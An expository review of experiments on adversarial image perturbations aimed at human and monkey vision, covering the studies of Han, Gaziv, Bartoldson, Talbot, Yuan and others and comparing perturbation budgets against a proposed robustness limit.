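Brain imaging can help show whether the brain responds to perturbations that barely change people's answers. In *Representation of white- and black-box adversarial examples in deep neural networks* (2019), Han, Yoon and colleagues used functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a rough measure of neural activity.

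Fourteen people were scanned while they looked at 48 pictures of human faces, animal faces, natural objects and artificial objects. Each picture appeared for 300 milliseconds at the centre of gaze. The pictures came in four versions: one unaltered, two with perturbations computed from the gradients of the network VGG19, and one with random noise. All of the altered versions made VGG19 label the picture "gibbon". The perturbation limit was 48 on the 0-to-255 scale, but one of the two attacks stopped as soon as it succeeded, so many of its changes may have been smaller.

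Participants pressed a button whenever a picture belonged to the same broad category (animate or inanimate) as the one before it. Neither the perturbations nor the random noise made them less accurate. But activity patterns in visual areas differed slightly and reliably between the perturbed pictures and the noisy ones. Han and colleagues conclude that the brain may represent adversarial pictures differently without any effect on what people experience.

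The first part of this conclusion fits the results with paired pictures, since the scans suggest that the visual system responds to more than the presence of noise.

The unchanged judgments are weaker evidence than they seem. Half of the pictures were human or animal faces, and a gibbon is also animate, so someone who saw a perturbed human face as a gibbon would still have pressed the correct button. The other half showed objects, and to change those answers a perturbation would have had to make an object look like an animal, which is a much larger change than making a cat look like a dog. The perturbations also came from a single network, whereas Elsayed and colleagues used ten to improve transfer. The experiment makes large effects on clear pictures less likely, but it could easily have missed a small shift towards "gibbon".

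### How strong a claim do these results support?

Perturbations made against ordinary networks can move human judgments in the intended direction. The evidence is good, because the effect appears with different pictures, classes and tasks, and changing only the question changes which picture people prefer. The effect holds for unrelated classes, without a time limit, and at a perturbation budget below the one in the crocodile conjecture.

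But the measured shifts are small, and they mostly appear when people are in a hurry or have to choose between two nearly identical pictures. At small perturbation budgets, they don't show that most clear pictures can be flipped to even *some* other class, let alone to any class an attacker chooses. The spider that people often took for a snake after a brief glimpse supports only the some-to-some claim, as does the altered cat. The rest of the evidence supports a different claim, that many pictures can be made to look very slightly more like another class without changing what people think they show.

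## How small a perturbation is known to change what people see?

Perturbations made against ordinary networks shift people's answers by a few percentage points, while those made against robustified networks can change most answers. In *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, Gaziv and colleagues used robustified networks to alter photographs of animals, and about 90% of people's answers no longer named the original animal. The changes to the photographs were less than a quarter of the distance between two typical photographs.

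### Attacks computed on robustified networks

Gaziv and colleagues used four copies of ResNet-50, the type of network in Wichmann and Geirhos's banana example. One had ordinary training, and the other three had adversarial training with L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. The researchers attacked each network with budgets of up to 50, but concentrated on those up to 30, because random noise of that size doesn't affect how people classify pictures. A budget of 30 is ten times what the network trained at 3 had learned to withstand, and perturbations of that size fooled it easily.

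The 119 participants took part online. Each picture was about 6 degrees wide and appeared at the centre of the screen for 200 milliseconds. Participants then chose from dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect, with no time limit. The researchers also mixed in blue circles and triangles, used mistakes on these to work out how often each person pressed a button at random, and corrected the results accordingly.

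In the untargeted attacks, perturbations from the network trained at 3 had the largest effect. With a budget of 30, they produced the 90% disruption rate, while perturbations of the same size from the ordinary network barely changed people's answers. Results were similar for viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds, so the effect doesn't depend on brief viewing, unlike most of the effect that Elsayed and colleagues found.

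Gaziv and colleagues also tested the perturbations on a separately trained network with the same design and training method as the one that produced them. Perturbations typically had to be about twice as large for people to make errors as often as this network did. Because the two networks were so similar, the perturbations were probably better suited to the second network than to people. The result therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people are twice as robust.

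In the targeted attacks, people chose the intended animal about 60% of the time at an L2 limit of 30, compared with 11% expected from guessing. As a control, the researchers blended each photograph with a real photograph of the target animal, up to the same limit, which had almost no effect. They estimated that perturbations from the best network moved more than 10% of answers to the target at a limit of about 9, while blending needed a limit of about 47 to do the same.

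The attack also worked from other starting images. The success rate was 51% for new pictures of the same nine kinds of animal, 55% for assorted photographs from the internet and social media, and 70% for random static. The last two figures are harder to interpret. If a photograph showed none of the nine animals, there was no correct button, so people may only have chosen the animal it resembled most. Gaziv and colleagues note that the static often failed to become a convincing picture of the target.

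Some perturbations targeted two animals at once, such as a frog and a bird. People's answers tended to split between the two, though not perfectly, and the altered pictures didn't just place one animal beside the other. In another test, with nine new animal categories as targets, the perturbations still moved answers towards the chosen category, but less often on average.

At an L2 budget of 30, these results support the most-to-some claim for photographs of common animals, which is stronger than the some-to-some claim. They also show that an attacker can often choose the new category. Gaziv and colleagues leave open whether every photograph has such a perturbation and whether perturbations can reach every category.

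### Why robustified networks give better directions

An attack can change an image only by a limited amount, so it makes the changes that most affect the network's score. In an ordinary network, these are mostly changes to non-robust features, the faint patterns that seem to have little influence on people. Adversarial training makes the score less sensitive to those patterns, so the attack has to change something more visible.

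For example, suppose that an ordinary network's score changes by 20 for each unit of L2 distance along a faint pattern, but by only 1 along a visible feature, such as the shape of a muzzle. If the two directions are at right angles, an attack that follows the gradient with a budget of 30 changes the visible feature by

$$30\times\frac{1}{\sqrt{20^2+1^2}}\approx 1.5.$$

The rest of the budget goes into the faint pattern. Now suppose that adversarial training cuts the first slope to 0.5 and leaves the second at 1. The same attack changes the visible feature by

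$$30\times\frac{1}{\sqrt{0.5^2+1^2}}\approx 27.$$

Someone who responds only to the muzzle would therefore see about 18 times as much relevant change, although both perturbations have the same size.

This explanation requires only that people and robustified networks use some of the same visible features, not that the networks work like brains. Gaziv and colleagues say they aren't claiming that human robustness comes from adversarial training.

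The effect also depends on how the network was adversarially trained. Perturbations from the network trained at 1 affected people less than those from the network trained at 3, probably because the first network still relied on more of the faint patterns. Training at 10 also produced weaker disruption than training at 3. The reason for this is less clear, but perhaps that network had stopped using smaller details that people do use. Gaziv and colleagues also report that networks trained against L-infinity perturbations produced significantly weaker targeted changes than those trained against L2 perturbations.

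### When small pictures stop matching their labels

Attacks on robustified networks can also change what people see in much smaller pictures. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a network that labelled 73.71% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly under AutoAttack, with a budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. The network got the other 2,629 of the 10,000 altered pictures wrong. Three members of the research team classified these 2,629 pictures and then the unaltered versions. The AI model GPT-4 also classified the altered pictures.

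The three people were about 25 percentage points less accurate on the altered pictures than on the originals. The published totals imply that they got about 64% of the altered pictures right, while GPT-4 got 44%. Bartoldson and colleagues still counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four judges gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 pictures were no longer valid. They call 39% of those "deceptive" because the network and most of the people made the same mistake. Most of the others didn't clearly show anything.

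If people correctly labelled every altered picture that the network got right, their average accuracy on all 10,000 would be 90.46%. This is probably slightly too high, because people also make some mistakes on easy pictures. It also measures how well people cope with attacks on a network, not attacks on people. Bartoldson and colleagues separately estimated how networks' robustness improves with more data and computing power, and predicted that it would level off at about the same figure. Some of the remaining errors on this benchmark may therefore be on pictures that no longer match their labels.

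The study has clear weaknesses. The three people were researchers on the project, and they always saw the altered version of a picture before the original, so the second look may have helped them. The study also included no comparison with random changes of the same size. The pictures are only 32 pixels wide, so a few pixels can make up a whole ear. But ordinary loss of quality doesn't easily explain the deceptive pictures, because the people made the same errors as the network.

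### Making the correct answer easier to see

The same method can push a picture further towards its correct class. *L-WISE* (Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues, 2024) used a robustified ResNet-50 to do this with photographs of 16 kinds of animal. The researchers showed each picture for only 17 milliseconds, so that people would often make mistakes. The 62 participants identified 75% of the unaltered pictures correctly. Strengthening the correct class with an L2 budget of 20 raised accuracy to 84%, and the gain was larger for difficult pictures. Three standard ways of improving contrast and lighting had no significant effect, although they changed the pictures by an L2 distance of more than 20 on average.

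The improvement in accuracy is good evidence that these perturbations carry information about the class that people can use. A perturbation that only added noise or hid useful details wouldn't make people more accurate.

Talbot and colleagues then used the method to teach people unfamiliar categories. Participants learned to distinguish four species of moth, four types of skin lesion, or healthy from precancerous colon tissue. They could look at each picture for up to 10 seconds. Training began with an L2 budget of 8, which the researchers halved after each block of 16 pictures and reduced to zero after the sixth block. They also started with easier pictures, which they chose using the network's score for the correct class.

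Everyone took the final test on randomly chosen, unaltered pictures. People trained with the method classified 60% of moths correctly, compared with 47% for a control group, and 47% of skin lesions, compared with 38%. Guessing would have given 25% in both tasks. Across the three tasks, the method increased people's margin above chance by 33% to 72%, and they finished the training 20% to 23% faster.

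The choice of easier pictures could explain some of this, so the researchers also tested the perturbations alone, using randomly chosen pictures. The tapering perturbations raised accuracy to 58% for moths and 45% for skin lesions. When they shuffled the same training so that the strongest perturbations no longer came first, accuracy was 53% for moths and 39% for skin lesions, and the skin lesion result wasn't reliably better than the control group's.

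These experiments measure learning, so they don't show how much any one perturbation changed what people saw. But they suggest what the perturbations change. For example, the perturbations enlarged the distinctive spots on one moth species' wings, and they blurred or nearly erased the buffalo behind an antelope in a photograph. Someone with image-editing software might make the same changes for the same purpose.

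### Comparing the budgets

The table compares L2 and L-infinity budgets by the root-mean-square change per pixel value, in steps on the 0-to-255 scale. To convert an L2 budget for a picture 224 pixels wide, we divide it by 388 and multiply by 255. For an L-infinity budget, the table gives the limit on each value, which the root-mean-square change can't exceed.

| Test | Picture size | Viewing time | Largest root-mean-square change | Effect |
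|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crocodile conjecture (Wichmann and Geirhos) | 224 pixels, centre of gaze | At least 100–200 ms | 2.6 | Predicts no change from banana to crocodile |
| Veerabadran and colleagues, two versions side by side | Varied with participants' screens | No limit | 2 to 16 | At 2, 52% chose the predicted version (chance 50%) |
| Gaziv and colleagues, L2 of 9 | 224 pixels, 6° | 200 ms | 6 | Just over 10% chose the target |
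| Gaziv and colleagues, L2 of 30 | 224 pixels, 6° | 200 ms | 20 | 60% chose the target. In untargeted attacks, 90% no longer named the original |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 32 pixels | No limit | 8 | Accuracy about 25 points lower on pictures that fooled a network |
| Fort's lecture audience | 32 pixels | Informal | 8 | Most chose the network's label for two pictures |
| Talbot and colleagues, L2 of 20 | 224 pixels | 17 ms | 13 | Accuracy rose from 75% to 84% |
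| Talbot and colleagues, L2 of 8, falling to 0 | 224 pixels | Up to 10 s | 5 | Better learning of new categories |
| Elsayed and colleagues | 14.2° | 63–71 ms | 32 | Error rate 4 to 9 points higher than with the upside-down control |
| Han and colleagues | Centre of gaze | 300 ms | 48 | No drop in accuracy at telling animate from inanimate |

(The conversions for Talbot and colleagues and for the conjecture assume the usual picture size for ResNet-50.)

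The size of a perturbation doesn't determine its effect. Elsayed and colleagues allowed larger changes than Gaziv and colleagues and showed the pictures for less time, but found a far smaller effect. This is probably mainly because they used a different surrogate, since Gaziv and colleagues also found almost no effect when they used an ordinary network.

The smallest perturbation known to affect people therefore depends on how large an effect we require. A change of 2 steps per value can produce a slight preference between two versions of a picture. Changing a tenth of answers to a chosen animal took about 6 steps, and changing most of them took up to 20.

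None of these experiments refutes the crocodile conjecture, whose limit allows an L2 distance of at most 3.9. The budget of 9 is more than twice that limit, and the budget of 30 is about eight times the limit, though still under a quarter of the roughly 130 between typical photographs. In the targeted experiments, a budget of 3.9 moved fewer than 10% of answers to the chosen animal, and the categories were all animals, which are more alike than bananas and crocodiles.

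The conjecture's limit is also stricter than an L2 limit of 3.9, because an L2 limit lets an attacker concentrate the change in a small area. With an L2 limit of 30, for example, an attacker could change every value in a patch 69 pixels square by a quarter of the full range. The patch would cover nearly a tenth of the picture, which may be enough to repaint an animal's face. Under the conjecture's limit, no value in that patch could change by more than two steps.

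### Near boundaries or edited pictures?

Gaziv and colleagues conclude that images lie unexpectedly close to the boundaries between human categories. Their controls support this, since neither random noise of size 30 nor a real photograph of the target animal, mixed in up to the same limit, changes people's answers. The perturbations change answers only because they point in particular directions, as adversarial perturbations of networks do. Before this experiment, it was reasonable to think that no change of this size would alter people's answers.

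But if a perturbation gives a dog the eyes, beak and feathers of a bird, a viewer who answers "bird" may be describing the picture accurately. In that case, the perturbation is better described as a small edit to what the picture shows. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* argues similarly that searching for adversarial examples against a truly robust classifier means searching for the smallest change that alters what a picture "really" looks like to people. One reader of the essay nevertheless took the experiment by Gaziv and colleagues as evidence that people aren't fully robust.

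Bartoldson and colleagues describe their own pictures in two ways. In one caption, they say that the pictures show "brittleness in human visual perception", which implies that a picture of a horse still shows a horse and that the people and the network were both wrong to change their answers. In their main analysis, they treat such pictures as invalid, which implies that the picture now shows something else and that both were right. Removing these pictures from the benchmark raises their network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%.

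For perturbations as large as 30, the second description seems more accurate. The effect doesn't fade with longer viewing, at least up to 800 milliseconds, and the attack works by changing visible features. The work on learning also supports this description, since the perturbations that helped people emphasised features that actually distinguish the categories.

The first description is still true, because the L2 distance to a picture that people classify differently is much smaller than most people would have guessed. But L2 distance is a poor measure of how much a picture has visibly changed, so a short distance doesn't necessarily mean that human vision is fragile. A useful test would give skilled illustrators the same photographs, the same target animals and the same limit on L2 distance. If they succeeded about as often as the attack did, we would have little reason to think the attack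 had found a hidden weakness in human vision. The case for such a weakness would be stronger if they almost always failed.

But if every successful perturbation is called an edit, adversarial perturbations for people are impossible by definition. Setting a size limit in advance avoids this. The pictures made by Gaziv and colleagues count as adversarial at an L2 budget of 30 if the standard is to compare people's answers before and after a change. The limit that Wichmann and Geirhos chose leaves an attacker almost no room to repaint anything, so a success within it would be much harder to dismiss as an edit.

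### How far can we trust the surrogate?

Robustified networks are better surrogates than ordinary ones, but they still classify many pictures differently from people. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested this by searching a picture generator's inputs for pictures that two robustified networks confidently classified differently, for example one as a lion and the other as a race car. The search started from the generator rather than a photograph, so these pictures aren't small perturbations of anything.

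The researchers used four robustified networks and eight categories to make 1,008 pictures, each designed to make two of the networks disagree. Sixty people chose between the two networks' labels with no time limit, and ten people judged each picture. Each network agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. A person's answer matched the majority of the other participants about 86% of the time. Even on pictures where all ten people agreed, the networks matched their choice no more often than chance.

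These figures are weaker evidence against the networks than they seem, because the average agreement across the four had to be about 50%. The two networks in each pair always disagreed, so exactly one of them matched whichever label a person chose. The experiment could still have shown that one network was much closer to people than the others. Reznik and colleagues calculated that a network with human-like categories would have agreed with people 85.5% to 87.9% of the time, and none of the four came close to that.

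Reznik and colleagues avoided this problem in a further test by showing the same pictures to 17 other robustified networks, which had played no part in making them. These networks agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The comparison still favours people somewhat, because the researchers chose pictures that divide robustified networks, and nobody has searched for pictures that divide people in the same way. But the result suggests that the mismatch isn't limited to the four networks.

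This is compatible with the results of Gaziv and colleagues. Adversarial training only requires a network to keep giving the same answers for pictures close to its training pictures. It does little to determine where the boundaries lie further away, so a network can share many visible features with people and still draw its boundaries in different places. The networks Reznik and colleagues tested also had L-infinity training, which Gaziv and colleagues had found less effective for targeted changes.

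Networks that were more accurate under attack did not reliably agree with people more often. Researchers choosing a network as a surrogate for human vision therefore can't rely on its robustness ranking alone and have to test its perturbations on people.

The mismatch is also a reason to treat the smallest successful perturbation found so far as only an upper limit on the distance to people's nearest boundary, since the surrogate may have missed a shorter route. Suppose that human judgments changed at a constant rate along each direction, and that a perturbation of size 30 was just enough to reach the boundary. The nearest boundary would be only 3.9 away if the cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the person's steepest direction were 0.13. Nobody has measured this angle for human judgments. (A perturbation of size 3.9 would also have to be spread evenly over the picture to meet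 the conjecture's limit.)

Smaller changes can affect the visual system. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) used nearly imperceptible perturbations to cause large changes in the activity of monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual pathway. However, a change in neural activity does not necessarily change a judgment.

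People seem stable against perturbations of size 3.9, but they also seemed stable at size 30 until researchers used a better surrogate. The stability at 3.9 might be real, or it might disappear with a better surrogate.

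## What has been learned by aiming perturbations at the brain's responses?

One way to improve a surrogate is to fit it to recordings from a brain. Several groups have done this with macaques, because researchers can place electrodes in their visual cortex. These experiments are the closest anyone has come to white-box access to a primate's vision, but the gradients still come from networks that predict the responses of a small number of neurons, not from the brain itself.

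### Fitting a network to neurons

Most of the experiments follow the same steps:

1. Show an animal many pictures and record how strongly a set of neurons responds to each.
2. Take a network that can already recognise objects, and fit weights that turn its internal activity into predictions of the recorded responses.
3. Choose a response to aim for, such as the pattern of activity that monkey faces usually produce.
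4. Take a new picture and follow the gradient of the predicted responses back to the pixels, changing the picture until the network predicts the chosen response.
5. Show the changed picture to the animal and record again.

If $\phi(x)$ is the network's internal activity for a picture $x$, $W$ the fitted weights and $r^*$ the chosen response, the fourth step looks for a small change $\delta$ that minimises

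$$\lVert W\phi(x+\delta) - r^*\rVert^2.$$

The recordings mainly determine $W$, but the gradient also passes through $\phi$, which the network learned from labelled photographs. If $\phi$ responds to faint patterns that the brain ignores, the attack will use them, and the responses of the animal's neurons won't change as predicted. Only the fifth step can reveal this, so a study that stops after the fourth has tested only the model.

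Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) showed that such predictions can hold in a living animal. They fitted AlexNet to neurons at an intermediate stage of the monkey visual pathway and used it to synthesise images for two tests, which Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020) describe in *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*. Images designed to excite a chosen neuron as much as possible did so more strongly than hundreds of naturalistic pictures. Images designed to excite one neuron without exciting the others recorded also came closer to that goal than the naturalistic pictures did.

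These images were not small changes to photographs, so the experiment had no perturbation budget. It also did not establish whether controlling the neurons changed what the monkeys perceived.

### From 22 neurons to a choice

Yuan and colleagues recorded 22 face-selective neurons in the inferior temporal cortex (IT) of one monkey and fitted a ResNet-101 network to the responses. They then altered photographs of human faces until the network predicted roughly the pattern of activity that monkey faces produce, and showed the altered photographs to monkeys and people.

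To score the neurons, the researchers trained a decoder, a simple classifier that labels a picture as human or monkey from the recorded responses alone. In the first version of the study, the largest root-mean-square change was 10 steps on the 0-to-255 scale. At that size, the decoder classified 32% to 38% of the altered human faces as monkeys, depending on the animal recorded. The perturbations worked about as well on two monkeys whose neurons had not been used to fit the network. Two other monkeys, which had learned to sort faces on a touchscreen, chose "monkey" for 56% and 46% of the altered human faces, compared with 24% for people.

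The monkeys do not seem to have been simply guessing, although guessing could explain rates near 50%. They had no reason to try on altered pictures, since they got a reward half of the time whatever they chose, but the control pictures had the same random rewards and misled them less often. Guessing would also have given each altered face about the same chance of being called a monkey, and the chances varied widely.

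Yuan and colleagues also edited faces by hand in Photoshop, adding features they had noticed seemed typical of monkeys, such as a wider mouth and a narrower nose. The root-mean-square change was about 9 steps. In the monkey whose neurons they had modelled, the decoder classified 1% of the hand-edited faces as monkeys, compared with 23% of the faces with computed perturbations of the same size. This suggests that the computed changes were more than an obvious edit. The comparison isn't fair, though, because nobody searched for the most efficient hand edit, and moving the outline of a mouth takes up much of the allowed change.

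One of the monkeys was then trained for a month in a way similar to adversarial training, with rewards for labelling altered faces according to the original photograph. It labelled 48% of new altered human faces as monkeys before the training, 27% after a week and 10% after a month. At that point it still mislabelled about 5% of unaltered human faces.

So the altered pictures still contained enough information to recover the original category. That counts against the idea that they had simply become pictures of monkeys, although the animal may have learned to recognise the marks left by the alteration. All the training and test pictures came from the same fitted network, and nobody tested whether the monkey would resist a different kind of attack.

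### A revision with different numbers

The revised version of the study used larger perturbations, with root-mean-square changes of 14 to 28 steps, and many more comparisons. At the largest size, the best perturbations from the neural model made people call 64% of the altered human faces monkeys. Changing half of people's answers took a perturbation of about 27 steps, 19 times the roughly 1.4 steps needed for an ensemble of 14 ordinary networks. Yuan and colleagues note that this comparison exaggerates the difference, because it is much easier to optimise a perturbation against a network than against a person.

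They also made perturbations against those 14 networks without using neural data. These barely affected monkey neurons or people, even at the largest size. Only four or five people judged each picture, so the experiment could easily have missed the shifts of a few percentage points that other researchers have found with ordinary networks.

Blending worked better than the neural model for making a monkey face look human. Blending the picture with the most similar of 250 human faces, after stretching and shifting that face to fit, misled people 77% of the time. Plain blending made a noise pattern look like a face 94% of the time. Blending had almost no effect on the animal photographs in the earlier experiment by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, probably because two faces line up much better than photographs of a dog and a crab.

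The results from the monkeys' neurons are less clear. The decoder classified only 19% of the altered human faces as monkeys when the perturbations came from the best version of the neural model, and 21% when they came from a network trained to translate human faces into monkey faces. But when the researchers flipped that network's changes upside down as a control, the decoder still classified 16% of the faces as monkeys. In the monkey-to-human direction, blurring or otherwise degrading the pictures also fooled the decoder, so Yuan and colleagues decided they couldn't interpret those results.

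The two versions are hard to reconcile. Changes in the revision could be nearly three times as large, yet they fooled the decoder less often. The animals, the training of the decoder and the reported accuracy of the neural model all differ, and it is unclear which difference matters. In both versions, a model of 22 monkey neurons can help mislead people who have at least a second to look. The perturbations were about 3 to 11 times as large as the crocodile conjecture allows.

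### How sensitive is a single neuron?

Yuan and colleagues aimed at a pattern that stands for a category. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological*, instead asked how much a small perturbation can change the responses of individual neurons. McNeal and Ratan Murty define a comparable measure of sensitivity,

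$$s(\epsilon)=\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\,\lvert r(x+\delta)-r(x)\rvert,$$

where $r(x)$ is the response to picture $x$ and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget.

Researchers have to use a model to search for this maximum in a real neuron, so the largest change they record is only a lower limit on the neuron's sensitivity.

Guo and colleagues found that the neurons were about as sensitive to perturbations as the units of robustified networks. For example, one neuron normally responded most strongly to pictures of pressure gauges, but after small perturbations it responded most strongly to pictures of dogs.

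This doesn't make the neurons as fragile as ordinary networks. But many researchers had expected biological neurons to be more robust than any existing network, and had hoped to make networks robust by copying them. Guo and colleagues therefore found it puzzling that perception seems so stable when the neurons underlying it are so sensitive.

### Steering several sites at once

In their 2025 experiments, Gaziv and colleagues tried to change the activity of chosen IT sites without changing others. A site is the spot around one electrode, which usually picks up signals from several neurons. On the first day, they recorded a monkey's responses to at least 10,000 photographs. Overnight, they fitted a robustified ResNet-50 to the responses of typically ten sites and used its gradients to perturb new photographs. The next day, they showed the monkey the original and perturbed versions of each new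 photograph. They ran six such experiments with three monkeys.

In one experiment with seven sites, they made three perturbed versions of each of 50 photographs, each meant to excite a different site:

| Target site | Responses to the original photographs (spikes per second) | Average response to the perturbed photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54–294 | 514 |
| 2 | 78–223 | 252 |
| 3 | 27–164 | 152 |

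At the first two sites, the average perturbed photograph produced a stronger response than any of the originals. At the third, the average response was close to the top of the usual range. Responses at the other sites typically changed little.

They also targeted combinations of sites. On average, activity moved in the intended direction by 2.7 standard deviations of a site's responses to ordinary photographs, whose normal range spans about four. For a single picture, the intended change was 2.6 times as large as the unintended one. Averaged over pictures, it was 4.9 times as large, because the side effects differed between pictures and partly cancelled out. The fitted network had predicted larger shifts with fewer side effects, but it predicted fairly well which combinations would be easiest to shift.

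The effect persisted when the researchers imitated eye movements by showing a monkey eight parts of a scene in a row, for about 180 milliseconds each, and the shifts were of similar size. But they had computed a separate perturbation for each view in advance, and the fitted network predicts that no single perturbation would work on every picture. Someone trying this on a freely moving observer would have to predict each view and compute its perturbation before the eye arrived.

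The perturbations can't be compared directly with the crocodile conjecture. Gaziv and colleagues limited the predicted side effects on other sites, but they didn't limit the change to the pixels or report its size. They judged by eye that the changes were nearly imperceptible. They didn't test whether the monkeys could see the changes or would classify the pictures differently.

### Why might perception stay the same?

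Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022), in *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, argue that the apparent puzzle arises only if we assume that a few neurons carry an object's category. If many neurons carry it together, one neuron's response can change drastically without changing what the animal sees. They add that a system can be robust even if its individual neurons are not, and vice versa.

For example, suppose the brain distinguishes cats from dogs by adding up the responses of 1,000 neurons, and each neuron responds 0.2 standard deviations more strongly to dogs on average. The totals for a typical cat and a typical dog then differ by 200. Exciting one neuron by 5 standard deviations moves the total only a fortieth of the way from cat to dog.

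However, an attacker who aims at the total needs to raise it by only 100 to reach the midpoint, or 0.1 standard deviations per neuron. The tiny changes add up, as they do in a linear classifier. Pooling therefore protects well against attacks on single neurons, but not against a perturbation that nudges most of them in the right direction. It is an open question whether a small change to a picture can do that.

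The evidence for pooling is mostly indirect. Lonnqvist and colleagues reason that IT is selective for category, so if the perturbations changed single neurons without fooling the monkey, recognition must depend on many neurons together. But they only assume that the monkey wasn't fooled. The experiments by Gaziv and colleagues don't settle the matter either, because the researchers tried to keep the other recorded sites steady. We would expect pooling to keep the monkeys' perception stable under those conditions, but such stability wouldn't show that perception can withstand an attack on the whole population.

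The attack by Yuan and colleagues comes closer to such a test, because it aimed at the pattern for a whole category. Behaviour changed more than the neurons seemed to, which is the opposite of the gap that puzzled Guo and colleagues. In the first version, monkeys chose the wrong category about half of the time and the decoder about a third. In the revision, the best perturbations from the neural model misled people 64% of the time and the decoder 19%. The comparison is rough, since the recordings and the choices came from different animals, and a decoder that uses a handful of neurons may miss much of the change.

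Gaziv and colleagues suggest a related explanation, that many different states of IT may produce the same percept. Later brain areas might ignore changes in some directions, however large. This would protect people better than pooling alone, but only against perturbations that cause no other changes. The researchers suggest the explanation because the pictures looked almost unchanged while the neurons responded very differently. To test it, they would have to measure perception and neural activity for the same pictures.

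Another possibility is that randomness in neural responses hides the change. *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) studied artificial networks with noisy units and found that their responses to original and perturbed inputs overlapped. The noise made both visual and auditory networks more robust but somewhat less accurate on unaltered inputs. If the brain works in the same way, a later area might be unable to distinguish the perturbed input from the original.

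But noise is unlikely to hide changes as large as those in the table. The researchers counted spikes for a tenth of a second, so the first site produced at most about 29 spikes for an original photograph and about 51 for an average perturbed one. If the variance of the count equals its mean, the two counts differ by three to four standard deviations on a single viewing. Noise could still hide the much smaller changes that a weak perturbation would cause across many neurons.

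It is also possible that perception does change and nobody has looked closely enough. Perturbations from robustified networks can change people's answers, so a monkey might not see every picture in these experiments normally. Researchers could test this by recording from a monkey's IT while it sorts the pictures on a touchscreen.

### Experiments on models of the brain

Some recent work hasn't measured how the brain responds to the perturbed pictures. McNeal and Ratan Murty used existing brain scans of four people viewing the same 1,000 pictures. They fitted 14 ordinary networks and several robustified ones to activity in three brain areas that respond mainly to faces, bodies or scenes. Then they perturbed pictures to change the predicted activity, with an L2 budget of 5. That is a root-mean-square change of about 3 steps, which people in a small pilot test couldn't detect.

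The ordinary networks predicted the scans well, but their predictions were very easy to change. Adding a barely visible perturbation to a photograph of a face moved the face area's predicted response to the far end of its range, while a shuffled version of the same perturbation had almost no effect. Perturbations made for one ordinary network rarely worked on another, and the networks' most sensitive directions were nearly unrelated.

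Robustified networks needed larger perturbations to produce the same effect, but the changes transferred better and made visual sense. Perturbations aimed at the face area made pictures look more or less like faces. Those aimed at the scene area turned people into parts of the background, or blurred and erased parts of the scene.

McNeal and Ratan Murty infer that the robustified networks are closer to the brain, partly because they expect that imperceptible changes to a picture won't alter the brain's responses. The recordings from monkeys cast doubt on that expectation, at least for individual neurons and small groups of them. It may still hold for brain scans, where each measurement averages over a very large number of neurons. The researchers acknowledge that finding out would require showing the perturbed pictures to people in a scanner.

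Other groups build "digital twins", fitted networks that stand in for an animal in simulated experiments. *Integrative characterization of the topography of V4 neural codes using deep learning* (2025) uses one for V4, an intermediate visual area. The researchers fitted it to images of calcium signals, an indirect measure of neural activity, from three macaques. The twin predicts the average activity of patches of cortex 90 micrometres across, rather than the activity of single neurons.

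*Letting the neural code speak* (2026) models individual neurons in monkey V1 and V4, using a robustified ResNet-50 for V4. The researchers kept only neurons whose responses the model predicted with a correlation above 0.4, which left 438 neurons in V1 (84% of those recorded) and 205 in V4 (52%). Anyone who computed a perturbation on the V4 model would therefore have no prediction of its effect on the other 48% of the recorded V4 neurons.

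### Do robustified networks resemble the brain?

Gaziv and colleagues used a robustified network to steer monkey neurons, and McNeal and Ratan Murty think such networks capture the directions that matter to the brain. In *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025) compared which pictures different observers find hard to classify and found a much weaker resemblance between networks and the brain.

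The researchers used recordings from V4 and IT in two monkeys that had looked at 3,200 pictures of eight kinds of object, such as boats, cars and chairs. For each pair of categories, they found the combination of neurons that best separated the two and used it to give every picture a score. A boat's score might place it clearly among the boats or close to the cars. They did the same for each network, then measured how well the scores of two observers correlated within each category. After correcting for noise, a correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement.

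| Observers | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The two monkeys | 0.57 |
| Ordinary networks and monkeys | 0.29 |
| Robustified networks and monkeys | 0.27 |
| Networks trained on larger collections and monkeys | 0.24 |
| Robustified networks with one another | 0.69 |

Adversarial training therefore made networks more like one another but not more like monkeys. This matters when choosing a surrogate, because a perturbation that transfers from one robustified network to another may only be exploiting a trait those networks share. Among the ordinary networks, the more accurate ones tended to agree less with the monkeys.

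The result doesn't contradict the success of Gaziv and colleagues. Qian and colleagues compared responses to ordinary pictures, which are far apart, whereas an attacker needs to know how responses change close to one picture. They also used each network's last layer before the class scores without fitting it to neurons, while Gaziv and colleagues fitted an earlier stage to each animal's neurons. A network could be useful for predicting how responses change near one picture even if it differs from the brain in which boats it treats as most similar to cars. Qian and colleagues had data from about 100 neurons in each of only two monkeys, and they warn against extending the result to people without further evidence.

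A network with the right internal features may still be a poor guide if its fit to the neurons is imperfect. Gaziv and colleagues tested this in a simulation by treating some of their network's own units as an animal's neurons and fitting the network to them in the usual way. Because the features were exactly right, only the fitting could go wrong. Yet even with as many pictures as ImageNet contains, the ratio of intended to unintended change was only a fifth of what the fitted network predicted. With a real monkey, the features are only approximately right, and the recordings cover about ten sites in an area with roughly 10 million neurons.
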